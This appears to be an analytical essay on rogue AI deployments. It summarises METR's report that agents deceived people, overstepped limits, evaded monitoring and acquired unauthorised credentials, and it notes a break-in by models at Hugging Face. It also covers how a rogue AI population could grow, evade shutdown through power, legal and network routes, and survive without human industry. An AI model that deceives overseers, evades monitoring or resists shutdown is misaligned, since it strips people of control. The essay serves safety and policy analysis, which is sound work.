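METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether AI agents used by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment between 16 February and 16 March 2026. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI agents.

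It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant size from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

METR found that agents could complete some software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do.

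The evidence on motive was mixed. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, though, METR knew of no case in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. An agent could start a small rogue deployment without that aim, perhaps to get more computing power for a task it had been assigned.

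METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though its quality varied and agents could disable or fool it. Monitoring was easier because the most advanced models still had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, and monitors could read it.

Agents inside a developer already had access to more computing power than they would need, and none of these findings concerns a shortage of chips. The agents lacked the skill to hide their activity from people who owned the machines and were looking for them. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust "in the coming months".

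METR acknowledges that the exercise had weaknesses. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could withdraw without the public finding out, and every company could redact non-public details. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor relevant enough, but it says it stands by its conclusions. Any bias probably makes the report too kind rather than too harsh, because a company with something embarrassing to hide could have left.

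METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. On 5 December, its home page featured several newer investigations but no second Frontier Risk Report. The later reviews are narrower. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's account of misalignment, but drew only on the company's internal report. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

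The best public assessment of rogue deployments is nine months old, and METR expected it to go out of date quickly. The Hugging Face break-in in July at least shows that models can now gain access to computers outside their developer without permission. Agents in December may also be better at hiding than those METR studied in the spring.

### How large a rogue population could grow

The strongest reason to doubt that replication would lead to disaster is that a rogue AI population might struggle to grow. It would compete for chips with companies that buy them openly. It might get some, but governments and chip makers could shut it out of most of the supply, and they would presumably guard new and better chips more and more carefully once they knew what was happening.

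Renting the 1,600 chips for a hundred copies of a one-terabyte model would cost $35 million to $56 million a year. That is a lot for a criminal but not much for a medium-sized company. To match the computing power that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, the population would have to spend roughly $37 billion to $60 billion a year. That would make it one of the world's largest buyers of computing power, and it is hard to see how it could stay secret.

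An AI population that didn't add chips would also fall behind. If the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.5-fold each year, a population with 1,600 chips would need 4,000 after one year and 10,000 after two to keep its share. Its developer would be training better models with many more chips than that.

*Signals in the Noise* points out that an AI agent, unlike a human criminal who rents another office, becomes more capable as it gets more computing power, which can help it get still more. But each round of growth also adds bills, suppliers and network traffic that somebody might notice. If a population of agents doubled in size, its chances of being caught would double too, unless it also became more careful. Agents as weak at stealth as the ones METR examined would probably be caught before they improved enough to avoid detection.

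If governments decided to slow AI development, legitimate companies would stop pulling ahead, and a rogue population that kept working on better models could catch up. Governments that could agree on a serious slowdown could probably also agree to restrict the chips available to rogue agents. But finding every rogue copy would be harder than slowing down a handful of large companies, because the copies would be trying to hide, while governments can locate the companies and deal with them through the law.

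The world's supply of chips therefore hardly limits a small operation. Until recently, the limit was skill. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) estimated that autonomous replication would require the ability to complete software tasks that take a person weeks. At the time, GPT-5 could complete tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes half the time. By the following spring, METR was seeing agents finish some projects that would take a person weeks. It is still difficult for an AI to stay hidden and, if it is running outside its developer's systems, to find machines it can break into or pass the identity checks required to rent them. Those checks help most if they apply to small customers as well as large ones, because a rogue AI that only wanted to keep running would have no reason to become a large customer.

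Hardware becomes a limit when a misaligned AI tries to expand. It can hide among millions of ordinary users while it needs only a few chips, but to get a few hundred thousand, it has to deal with the small number of companies that have that many.

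## Cutting the electricity or the network

People make two claims about electricity as a limit on AI. One is that power is a bottleneck, because it is scarce and AI can grow only as fast as companies can build power plants and grid connections. The other is that power is a chokepoint, because somebody could cut it off from a dangerous system in an emergency. The first claim doesn't imply the second, since power could be scarce and still be hard to cut off in time.

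### How much power the chips use

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which together would draw more than 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City. That works out to roughly 670 watts per H100-equivalent, so a cluster of 1,000 would draw about 0.67 megawatts.

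Those figures cover only the chips, but the rest of the server and the cooling also use power. A worked example in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes 1,500 watts for each H100 and its share of the server, or 1.5 megawatts for 1,000 of them before cooling. Newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, when Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing power at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or some 1,100 watts each. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents therefore probably needs between one and two megawatts, about as much as 800 to 1,600 average American homes.

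The 16 H100s that can hold a one-terabyte model would draw about 24 kilowatts, about as much as 19 homes use. A small model on one gaming card uses less power than an electric kettle. A utility would have no reason to notice either.

### Scarce power slows growth

Until recently, difficulty getting grid power was holding back data centre construction in the United States, according to *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026). Public opposition has also made building harder. In a March 2026 Gallup poll cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026), 71 percent of US adults opposed AI data centres in their local area.

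To avoid waiting for a grid connection, developers had proposed more than 115 gigawatts of off-grid gas plants of their own by October 2026, according to figures from the data company Cleanview in *Clean energy's role in the AI transformation* (Haq, 2026). That is more than ten times what all the chips in Epoch AI's January estimate would draw, though much of it may never be built. Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt site in West Texas, Pomerantz reports. At OpenAI's ratio of power to computing, that would be enough for almost 7 million H100-equivalents, a third of all those sold by the end of 2025.

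A power shortage, much like a shortage of new chips, delays machines not yet switched on but doesn't affect those already running. It would hold back a misaligned AI that needed a large new data centre, but not one that only needed to keep running, which would use a data centre that already had power.

### The six steps before and including a power cut

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, is the most detailed public study of an emergency power cut. It concludes that US officials currently have no quick, legal way to stop an escaped AI by cutting its electricity. The paper covers only American authorities and the places where leading American models run.

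Colgan and colleagues treat a power cut as the last of six steps, because it is the least precise and the most costly:

| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the AI | The developer or the company using the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntarily disconnect it from the network and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | It has accounts or digital keys that nobody knows about |
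| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force others to disconnect the facility from the network | Internet carriers, exchanges and the building's operator | Many companies have to act, a single missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
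| 6. Disconnect the facility from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or the AI uses computers outside the United States |

The paper finds early signs of trouble at the first two steps. AI agents may be able to get around monitoring during tests, and some have acquired and used credentials their operators didn't know about.

Companies are focusing mostly on the early steps. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI overhauled its response system and set a goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Axios points out that a powerful AI system runs across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull.

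If a company cooperates, it can turn off its models without anyone cutting the electricity. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts how two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government, not for any technical or business reason. The episode is good evidence that a government can get a commercial service turned off, but much weaker evidence that it could stop a rogue AI, which might be running somewhere its developer could not reach.

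Cutting the power matters only if the earlier steps fail. Colgan and colleagues describe four ways they could fail. The developer might be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, or unable to act because the AI is acting on its own. The AI might have taken over the company's credentials and monitoring. Or people might take too long to agree that they had lost control.

These four events are not independent, because a capable AI could try to cause all of them. It could deceive or threaten the people who would order a shutdown, or give them false monitoring data so that nobody thought anything was wrong. Multiplying the four probabilities could therefore understate the risk. If each event had a one in ten chance, the result would be only one in 10,000.

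### The case in which a power cut would help most

In a mild incident, the operator would turn the machines off. In an emergency that threatened civilisation, officials would probably ignore the legal obstacles. Colgan and colleagues therefore focus on cases in between, where a moderately dangerous AI is running on machines that people can identify, but no developer can shut down the software.

In their example, a developer licenses a closed model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for commercial cyber work and runs it as an agent in a colocation data centre, a building where companies rent space for computing. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the agent or its hardware. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into the systems of a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems and utilities, and begins extracting payments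 from them. The firm sees nothing wrong because the agent gives it false logs.

This agent would be a good target for a power cut because it runs in one building, on rented hardware. A cut could still be expensive for other tenants, since a colocation building usually has several and their machines would lose power too.

The example also depends on the agent staying where it is. According to the paper, pulling the plug is unlikely to work against an AI that can set itself up elsewhere before people detect it and issue an order. In the Palisade experiments, an agent needed 30 to 60 minutes to copy a model to a prepared server, and the agent in this example has had weeks. However, it might not find servers that can run its best models, because hospitals and utilities rarely own servers with enough AI chips for a frontier model. A shortage of suitable hardware would make the power cut more useful.

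### What could defeat an order to cut the power

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways such an order could fail, including difficulty finding the AI's machines, backup power at the site, and legal and institutional uncertainties.

If a utility cut a data centre's grid power to stop a rogue AI, it might only start the backup generators, because data centres are supposed to survive the loss of the grid. In two recent events, according to the paper, on-site power kept data centres running after their grid connection was severed. In the summer of 2024, voltage fluctuations near Washington forced 60 data centres to switch abruptly to their own generators, according to *Personal Power Plants*, an article from the American law firm Holland & Hart.

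A site running on generators would eventually need fuel deliveries. An off-grid site with its own gas plant has no grid connection to cut, so anyone trying to stop it would have to go to whoever runs the plant or supplies its gas. If the data centre's operator also runs the plant, the sixth step depends on the same people as the fourth.

There is also a strong case for making data centres harder to turn off. Hospitals, banks and government agencies depend on them, and most power failures are unrelated to rogue AI. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for at least $500 billion of extra investment in power generation for AI by 2030, partly to protect against disruptions. Protecting a site against accidents and attacks would also tend to make it harder to stop an AI by cutting the power, unless the site's designers included a way to shut down the backup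 supply.

A sudden disconnection can affect people far from the data centre. 404 Media reported that lights flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago when one data centre disconnected from PJM, a grid that serves 67 million customers in 13 states. Flickering lights would be acceptable if they were the only side effect of stopping a dangerous AI, but disconnecting several large sites at once could affect the grid more seriously.

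### The legal position

The main obstacle to a quick power cut is legal, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), a report on the Brown paper. American grid rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, and the people who wrote them did not expect that a computer acting by itself in one building could endanger people thousands of miles away.

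US electricity law is largely about supplying customers on fair terms. Wiseman and McHale (2026), in the Harvard Environmental Law Review, examine how data centres and other very large customers strain the requirement that service be "just, reasonable, and not unduly discriminatory". They discuss who should have priority and who should pay when there isn't enough power for everyone, which is very different from deciding whether to cut off one customer because of what its computers are doing.

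If private companies don't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts. They consider disconnection from the grid "at best a weak backstop". A judge could order a data centre's operator to turn off the machines, which would avoid the problem of backup power if the operator obeyed. But the authorities would first have to persuade the court, and Heatmap News notes that the AI might copy itself elsewhere in the meantime.

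The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress whose sponsors include Representative Ted Lieu, would rely on AI companies to disable or slow their own technical processes and involves no physical switch, according to DW. Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to carry out that decision. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that building a shutdown mechanism into AI systems would itself create a security risk. This is a reasonable worry about any switch that works remotely through software, but it applies much less to a technician who has to walk into a building and turn off a particular machine.

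### If copies have already spread

Cutting the power to one building cannot stop an AI that is already running in many countries. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, examines what the United States could do in that situation. It assumes the AI is spreading worldwide and threatens an imminent catastrophe. It considers only measures that could have a global effect and that the United States might take alone at short notice.

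The most destructive of these is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear warhead exploding in space, which could damage electronics and power systems on the ground. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, about the area of Iceland. Reaching a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would therefore take about 150 explosions, spaced out so the atmosphere could recover between them.

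Even an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions might not destroy the AI's hardware. A metal-sided building without windows weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. Nobody could know how well the plan would work without trying it. The damage to power grids might hurt people more than the AI, particularly if the AI had shielded machines or could restore itself from backups. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

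Vermeer concludes that an electromagnetic pulse may not be a viable option. If people could identify the AI's locations, they would probably do better to cut the power to a group of data centres or a region. A regional power cut would be drastic, but much less so than detonating nuclear weapons.

The purpose of a global Internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers disrupting the system that directs traffic between networks, disrupting the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting cables and the exchange points where networks meet. All three are difficult because the Internet has no centre.

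Stopping the traffic between networks would require control over nearly all of the largest network companies at once, and many of them are outside the United States. The internet's naming system looks easier to control, because only 12 organisations run its top-level servers and nine have their headquarters in the United States. If those servers were shut down, however, most of the system would probably keep working for about a day, because other computers keep copies of the addresses. A capable AI might not need the names at all. The world also has more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Vermeer considers a complete physical shutdown impossible in any useful amount of time, though disconnecting the busiest places could slow traffic considerably.

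Every version of a shutdown would also hurt people, because financial systems, public safety, military operations and industrial controls all depend on the Internet. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. Its copies would keep running wherever they had hardware, and people would have to coordinate the search for them without the Internet.

Vermeer's last option is to use specialised AI against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would be self-replicating programs that spread to the same machines and used up the computing power the rogue AI needed. They would need advanced hacking abilities and would have to keep modifying themselves to compete. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of the rogue AI and remove them. Neither exists, and both would have to spread through other people's computers as effectively as the rogue AI.

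The hunter AI would also have to stay under human control, which might make it less effective against an opponent with no such restrictions. If its makers gave it more independence, they could end up with a second rogue AI. But the hunter would have a large advantage in computing power, because its makers could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to rely on scattered machines whose owners were trying to keep it out. The concentration of chips in a few companies would help the defenders, as long as the rogue AI had not taken over those companies' machines.

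Vermeer thinks specialised AI is more likely to work than the other two options, but calls it highly speculative. Vermeer also concludes that preventing such a crisis is essential and that governments should plan with other countries beforehand. Planning would let them respond in many places at once with local measures, which could include the power cuts that Vermeer left out of the analysis because they lack global reach.

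### Testing the case for energy as a safety lever

*There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* argues that large AI sites are hard to hide or move. It suggests that energy regulation could reveal what companies are building, in addition to providing an emergency switch. A company that wants several hundred megawatts has to tell the grid operator how much power it needs and where, often long before it installs any chips.

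This argument is convincing for large projects. Off-grid power weakens it somewhat, because fewer developers would have to apply for a connection, but it would be hard to hide a gas plant big enough for a frontier data centre. The argument doesn't work for a small rogue AI, because the 24 kilowatts needed for 16 H100s would not show up in an application for a grid connection.

The public record of where AI chips are is also incomplete. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Epoch AI's list of more than 60 very large data centres, some still under construction, had a combined capacity equal to about 27 percent of the world's deployed AI computing power. By November the list had grown to 96 sites, but according to AIAIAI.FYI it still covered only the largest. Cloud companies know where their own machines are, and governments could ask them, but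 it would be difficult to find out which machines a particular AI is using.

Before ordering a shutdown, officials would need to know where the incident was coming from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, and who controlled that intervention, according to *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026). They would also need a way to check that the intervention had worked. The options range from disconnecting one chip to disconnecting a whole data centre.

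Once officials have this information, they may not need to cut the grid supply. A 100-megawatt data centre could power roughly 67,000 H100s at 1,500 watts each, ignoring cooling. An AI running on 16 of them would use about one in 4,000 of the site's chips. If the operator knows which 16 and is willing to help, it can switch them off and leave everyone else's running. Cutting power to the whole site makes sense if the operator refuses, can't be reached or has lost control of its systems, and if the AI has no copies elsewhere.

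For these reasons, faster legal powers would help less than they seem to. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that quicker ways to shut down servers or data centres may be only "a minor palliative" if people recognise a dangerous jump in an AI's abilities too late. Faster powers would also help little if investigators were slow to find a rogue AI. Suppose they take ten days to notice an intrusion, about the typical figure Air and colleagues cite, and a court takes another day to order a shutdown. A law that let officials act immediately would cut the total from eleven days to ten. If investigators could find the AI within an hour, the day in court would become the main delay, and a faster legal procedure could determine whether the power went off before the AI had copied itself.

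## Whether an AI could do without human industry

Even if officials struggled to cut the power to a rogue AI, the AI would soon lose power if it killed everyone, because people operate power stations and supply their fuel and spare parts.

### Why killing everyone could be suicide

AI Impacts was answering a scenario from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* in which everyone on Earth dies in the same second. People would certainly lose that conflict, but the AI would not necessarily win, because nobody would be left to repair its power grid or replace its chips.

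Much of the knowledge an AI would need to do all this work itself isn't written down. Chip engineers learn a great deal through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have found their skills hard to copy. In his debate with Cotra, Lee imagines that every employee of the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

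Cotra has two answers. Companies have good commercial reasons to train AI on this kind of knowledge, so a future system might already have it. A generally intelligent system might also work it out by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error. Learning this way would be riskier for the AI, because the machines it runs on would be wearing out in the meantime.

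An AI that believed it had the necessary skills would still risk its existence by relying on them if it had never used them. Robots with excellent hands wouldn't remove that risk, since most people have excellent hands and still take years to learn a trade. The AI could practise first, but AI Impacts thinks people would notice an AI making semiconductors or running its own grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. That may be true today, but it would stop being true if companies hired AIs to run chip factories, because the AIs could then practise openly as part of their jobs.

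One reader complained that the essay leaves out how the AI might try to solve these problems and so misses obvious partial solutions, such as relying on the machines people leave behind or letting people automate industry first.

### How long the machines would last

Estimates of how long AI chips last vary widely. AI Impacts gives a range of five to seven years. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* quotes an anonymous AI architect at Google who gives a lifespan of one to three years under heavy use. But Google has eight-year-old AI chips running at full utilisation, according to Fortune (2025). The blogger Sean Goedecke reports that the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 never to have retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia began making in 2020. Goedecke adds that hard data are scarce. Cloud companies have an interest in saying their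 chips last long, so their claims deserve some caution.

Part of the disagreement arises because "lifetime" can mean either how long a chip is worth running or how long it runs before it breaks. As Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains, a data centre with limited power can earn much more per kilowatt from new chips, so its owner may scrap old ones that still work. An AI with no new chips to install would have no reason to do that, so what would matter is how often its hardware breaks.

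*ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites IBM's experience with its AI clusters, where 2 to 5 percent of the hardware failed each month and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If there were no vendors and every failure were permanent, at 2 percent a month half the machines would still work after almost three years and 30 percent after five. At 5 percent, half would still work after a little over a year and about 5 percent after five.

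Five percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 is still about a million, enough to hold about 60,000 copies of a one-terabyte model if something could gather the working chips into complete servers. The real losses would probably be smaller, because an AI could repair broken machines with parts from other broken ones. Goedecke mentions an anonymous comment about a university cluster that lost less than 20 percent of its chips in six years, or less than about 0.3 percent a month. This is only an anecdote, but the rate is a tenth or less of most values in IBM's range, and IBM's figure includes faults that a technician could fix.

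Failures would also disrupt work on the machines that kept running. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) analysed two and a half years of chip errors on Delta, a large AI computing system, and projected that bigger systems would need 5 to 20 percent spare capacity to cover them. An AI that ran on a few chips at a time could tolerate failures better than one that needed thousands to work together.

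Electricity would fail long before most chips did. People who doubt that an AI could survive alone expect grids to collapse within days of losing their staff, and the remaining generators to break down within weeks or months. These timings are guesses, since nobody has ever left a national grid unattended. But coal plants usually keep only weeks of fuel on site, and gas plants generally rely on a pipeline that somebody has to run. An AI that planned to build its own industry would therefore have very little time to do it on grid power.

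### Rebuilding from scrap

One reply to the dependence argument is a scenario in which the AI needs no power grid. In it, all humans are dead, and a single surviving AI, about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, runs on one chip connected to a solar panel. The AI controls two simple robots. They can start another copy of the AI whenever they find another chip and panel, and they can build more robots from old car parts for the copies to use.

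An AI without human industry could still collect plenty of existing hardware. Solar panels are designed to last 25 to 30 years. Besides the chips in data centres, there are unused processors in homes, offices and universities, according to Fortune. Games consoles also have graphics chips that could work. The robots wouldn't have to be very good, since cheap remote-controlled ones without fingers can already vacuum and cook a meal.

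The AI would eventually have to make new chips, but it could take its time and might not need today's supply chain, which chipmakers have optimised for cost rather than simplicity. For example, machines that draw circuits with a beam of electrons are far easier to build than EUV machines and can produce finer details. They are much too slow for a company with competitors, but an AI that had the planet to itself could fill warehouses with them and accept slower production.

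The power supply in this scenario looks manageable. Sixteen H100s need about 24 kilowatts. If solar panels average a fifth of their rated output, supplying that takes about 120 kilowatts of panels, or some 300 ordinary ones, plus batteries for the night. A small model on a gaming card could probably run on solar panels on the roof of one house, with batteries. The claim that everything would break within weeks or months is a good objection if the AI depends on the grid, but a weak one if it has its own panels and batteries.

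One of the scenario's two weaker assumptions is that an AI as capable as John von Neumann could run on a single chip from a home computer. Today's leading open-weight models need 8 to 16 data centre chips. If controlling a robot well took thousands, the AI might never gather enough in one place to get started.

The robots would also have to build new robots faster than the old ones wore out. Lee worries that humanoid robots generally might grind down an elbow motor after a week and have to go back to the factory, and in this scenario there is no factory. A population of robots grows only if each one makes more than one replacement during its working life, and robots made from scrap by other robots made from scrap would probably become less precise over time. Starting from two robots, it takes 19 doublings to reach a million. That would take under five years if the population doubled every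 three months, but 38 years if it doubled every two years, and by then most of the solar panels would be past their design life.

An AI that began with thousands of robots at many sites would have a much better chance of surviving without people, because it could withstand some bad luck. The two-robot scenario shows that an AI that wiped out humanity wouldn't necessarily destroy itself too. But it's hard to see why an AI that cared about its future would act with only two robots if it could wait for people to build more first.

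An AI might be able to do without human industry even without large robots. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems directing people and robots in laboratory research until they develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee expects that something like this might take decades even with very clever AIs. No existing technology is close enough to show who is right, so an estimate of how soon an AI could survive without people depends heavily on how likely one thinks this route is.

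### RAND's study of human extinction

RAND has looked at the same dependence from the other direction, by asking what an AI would need in order to kill everybody. Its report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* came out in May 2025. Vermeer, who also wrote the RAND paper on global shutdowns, led the work and describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

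The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove their starting hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They also set a very high bar for extinction. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

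They examined three scenarios:

- **Nuclear war.** An AI that somehow launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads would cause a catastrophe, but probably not extinction. People are too numerous and too widely spread.
- **Engineered disease.** The team could not rule this out. The AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** A few hundred megatons of gases far more potent than carbon dioxide could make the Earth uninhabitable. An AI would have to organise their manufacture on an industrial scale and hide it from international monitoring.

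According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, RAND called the third scenario a true extinction threat, though its researchers were unsure how AI would be instrumental in it. It also has the largest physical bottleneck of the scenarios, since it requires a chemical industry.

The team concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it aimed to do so, controlled the physical systems that create the threat, could persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and could keep going without human maintainers. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps by accident.

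The dependence argument is slightly stronger than AI Impacts' version of it, because an AI would have to keep running without human maintainers to kill everyone. In the disease scenario, the researchers expected the infrastructure that AI relies on to shut down once enough people had died, when the AI would still have survivors to find. Even an AI that didn't mind being destroyed would therefore have to outlast most of its victims to cause extinction, though it could kill a very large number of people without outlasting anyone.

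Critics object that the study covers killing people directly but not the possibility that people lose control first. Conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of some nine million people, surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then take as long as it liked and order people to build whatever it lacked.

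This is a good objection to using the study as reassurance about AI takeover. A nuclear war that left a few million survivors would also be a negative result by RAND's standard, and few people would find that reassuring. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and could bomb another city with planes built in German factories. An AI that wanted to rule by threats would also need its own weapons or control over someone else's, so it would still depend on industry, though for different things.

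### If people automate industry themselves

An AI could avoid most of these difficulties if people built the automated factories for it, and it wouldn't have to trick them into doing so. If robots could run a data centre more cheaply than human staff, companies would want to buy the robots and would help with whatever they couldn't yet do.

Researchers have made several estimates of how fast this could happen. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough note from the research group Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect three stages: AIs would first direct human workers, then run factories in which robots build more robots, and finally develop nanotechnology. They think the first stage alone could raise physical output about tenfold, because workers would become more productive, firms would be better run, and people who had lost office jobs would move into manual ones.

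For the second stage, they estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. One of their methods starts from American manufacturing, which each year produces goods worth roughly half as much as its buildings and equipment. If all those goods were new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in two years. They then shorten this time, assuming that AIs would manage factories much better than people do.

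*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar figure from better data. The US government publishes tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used the 2017 tables to calculate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work and most of the output went into making more machines. The economy would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Today's economy can't grow that fast because new factories need human workers, who can't be manufactured as machines can.

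Getting started would take longer. Binder estimates that total production would take several years to double for the first time, because few of the necessary robots exist. Electricity generation would take about four years to double.

Binder also considers what would happen if machines could do only 19 tasks in 20. The people who had done those 19 could move to the remaining one, so production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This is a strong argument that a few tasks machines can't do wouldn't prevent rapid growth. But an AI that wanted to get rid of people would still need them, because even an economy twenty times as large as today's would stop if nobody did the remaining task.

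These estimates assume that AI can already do any cognitive job and that the same ability lets it do physical work. Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, is an interview with Binder. The person who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder's analyses showed that such an explosion was possible but gave very little evidence of how likely it was.

A semiconductor engineer who develops AI tools for a chip factory made a much lower estimate for that industry. The engineer supposed that AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed and that capable humanoid robots arrived tomorrow. Over the next two or three years, chip output would grow by about 8.4 to 9.1 percent a year, up from 7 percent. For the most advanced chips, growth would rise from 14 percent to between 16.8 and 18.2 percent. Output doubles in about ten years at 7 percent annual growth and in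 eight years at 9.1 percent.

The engineer's reasons are mostly about how long chipmaking takes. A wafer can spend months going through thousands of steps. The steps affect each other in ways that nobody can fully simulate, so engineers have to make real wafers, look for defects, adjust the process and try again. An EUV machine takes months to assemble and months more to install and set up. Humanoid robots wouldn't speed up any of this much, because advanced chip factories are already automated except for maintenance and repair.

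The engineer calls the estimate a guess, and it covers only the first few years, when Binder also expects slow growth. They mainly disagree about what happens later. Binder's calculation averages over the whole economy, in which most factories are much simpler than a chip plant, so the engineer's experience suggests that chip production would grow more slowly than steel or truck production. But chip output is a poor guide to AI computing power. The stock of AI chips tripled in 2025 while chip factories grew far more slowly, because designers improved the chips and AI took a larger share of production.

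An AI that only wanted to survive without people would need to keep the existing chip factories working, but it would not need more of them each year, so growth may also be the wrong measure. The job that people still do in those factories is repairing the machines.

### The robots people make now

Factories around the world installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than twice as many as ten years earlier, according to IFR's *Focusing on High-End Precision Manufacturing*. Most are arms that stay in one place. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated the production of five kinds of robot for Epoch AI:

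| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The growth in humanoid robots is less impressive than it looks. It starts from a few hundred machines, and most buyers want them for research or marketing because the robots can't yet do much useful work.

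If humanoid robots became useful, production would be limited by the time it takes to build factories and the supply of reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. With an unlimited budget, a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, and the world makes enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry gets any. Denain and Rivière think suppliers could expand. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They assume that ordinary human engineers and managers are in charge, so a very capable AI might do better.

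Cotra guesses that sustaining the world's AI systems currently takes tens of millions of people, from miners to power plant staff. If the number were 20 million and one humanoid robot replaced each person, making enough robots would take about 7 to 13 years at 1.5 to 3 million a year, or two to four years at 5 to 10 million a year. Fewer robots might be enough because they can work through the night, but some of each year's production would have to replace robots that broke.

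The calculation also assumes that the robots would be in the right places with the right skills, which Lee doubts. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest, because that is cheaper than a humanoid. The remaining work is scattered around the world and has to be done on site, such as freeing a jammed machine in a Chilean mine. A highly automated economy could therefore keep needing many people for a long time, each doing very little of the total work.

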